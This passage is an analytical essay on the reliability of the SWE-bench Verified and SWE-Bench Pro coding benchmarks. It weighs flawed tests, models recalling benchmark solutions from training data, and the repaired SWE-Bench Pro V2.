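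OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. They counted tests that reject many correct solutions, but such tests can still accept the solution most programmers would write, which makes the task unfair but not impossible. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so at most 15 are impossible to pass.

Models may also have become better at guessing what the tests require. The pylint function `get_annotation` belongs in a file that already has one called `get_visibility`, so a model that follows the project's naming style might choose the right name.

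The third possibility is that models remember the solutions. Better programming alone is unlikely to explain the rise, given the scores on the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. The top 30 leaderboard entries, which date from May 2025 to February 2026, solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so it must have solved at least 87% of the flagged ones. Its gain was therefore at least 56 percentage points on the flagged tasks and at most 12 on the rest. Skill alone can't supply a detail that neither the issue nor the project's code contains, though a better programmer should gain more on the flagged tasks because they are also harder.

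Passing the tests does not prove that the code is right, either. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed patches that had passed and would have rejected many of them. Weak tests raise the scores of imperfect models but do not change the ceiling, because a perfect solver passes them anyway.

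### What the models had seen before

OpenAI first noticed signs of prior exposure when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes a note that Django may have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model had evidently learned this from Django's later history, but not necessarily from the benchmark, because Django's release notes describe the change.

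To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the solution and 15 turns to get each model to reveal it. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and in the strongest cases a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of the solution itself. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the issue.

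This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks were affected, so we can't calculate how many points the exposure added to their scores. One of its examples is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any model working on the task could have read the answer it quotes. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but that comment was in the code the models were given and was deleted only by the original fix.

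Other evidence supports this. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models recalled the paths of files in SWE-bench up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere.

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the idea that models simply memorised the answers, because scores on such benchmarks start near zero even though the material is already public (Press, 2026). This is a good argument against memory as the whole explanation, but it is less convincing for a model that can program well and needs to remember only the name of one parameter. Claude 2 would probably have failed most of these tasks even with that name.

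Anthropic also argued that memory did not explain the improvement in Claude Mythos Preview's score. It had a Claude model estimate how likely each patch was to have come from memory, then excluded every task where this check flagged a patch from any of the models being compared. The check looked for copied code and distinctive comments, so it could easily miss a patch in which the model remembered a single name and worked out the rest.

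Aggarwal and Hu propose testing this more directly by asking models for a task's unstated details, such as names, with and without access to the project's code. A model that gives the right name only with access to the code is probably inferring it, while one that correctly gives an arbitrary name from the issue alone was probably trained on it. Comparing models with different release dates would show whether this kind of recall has increased.

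### The replacement and its repair

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. It soon audited that benchmark too, and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) released a corrected version, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, after repairing 391 tasks and removing 89. They gave each rewritten task to an engineer who had not seen the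 original task or its solution, and kept the new wording only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Models can't reach the internet while they work, and their patches are graded on a clean copy of the project, so changes outside the patch earn no credit. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so at most four can be impossible to pass.

The corrected benchmark also gives a reason to distrust rankings on the old one:

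| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Its 51 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.4% | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.6% | 93.2% | 88.2% |

The two models score nearly the same on the repaired tasks but 16 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.6 Terra may have memorized more of the old solutions or be better at guessing unstated requirements. The difference could also come from the software used to run the models. Vals AI ran both with the same minimal set of tools, while Dan and colleagues ran each with its own company's coding agent, which may have helped Claude Sonnet 5 more.
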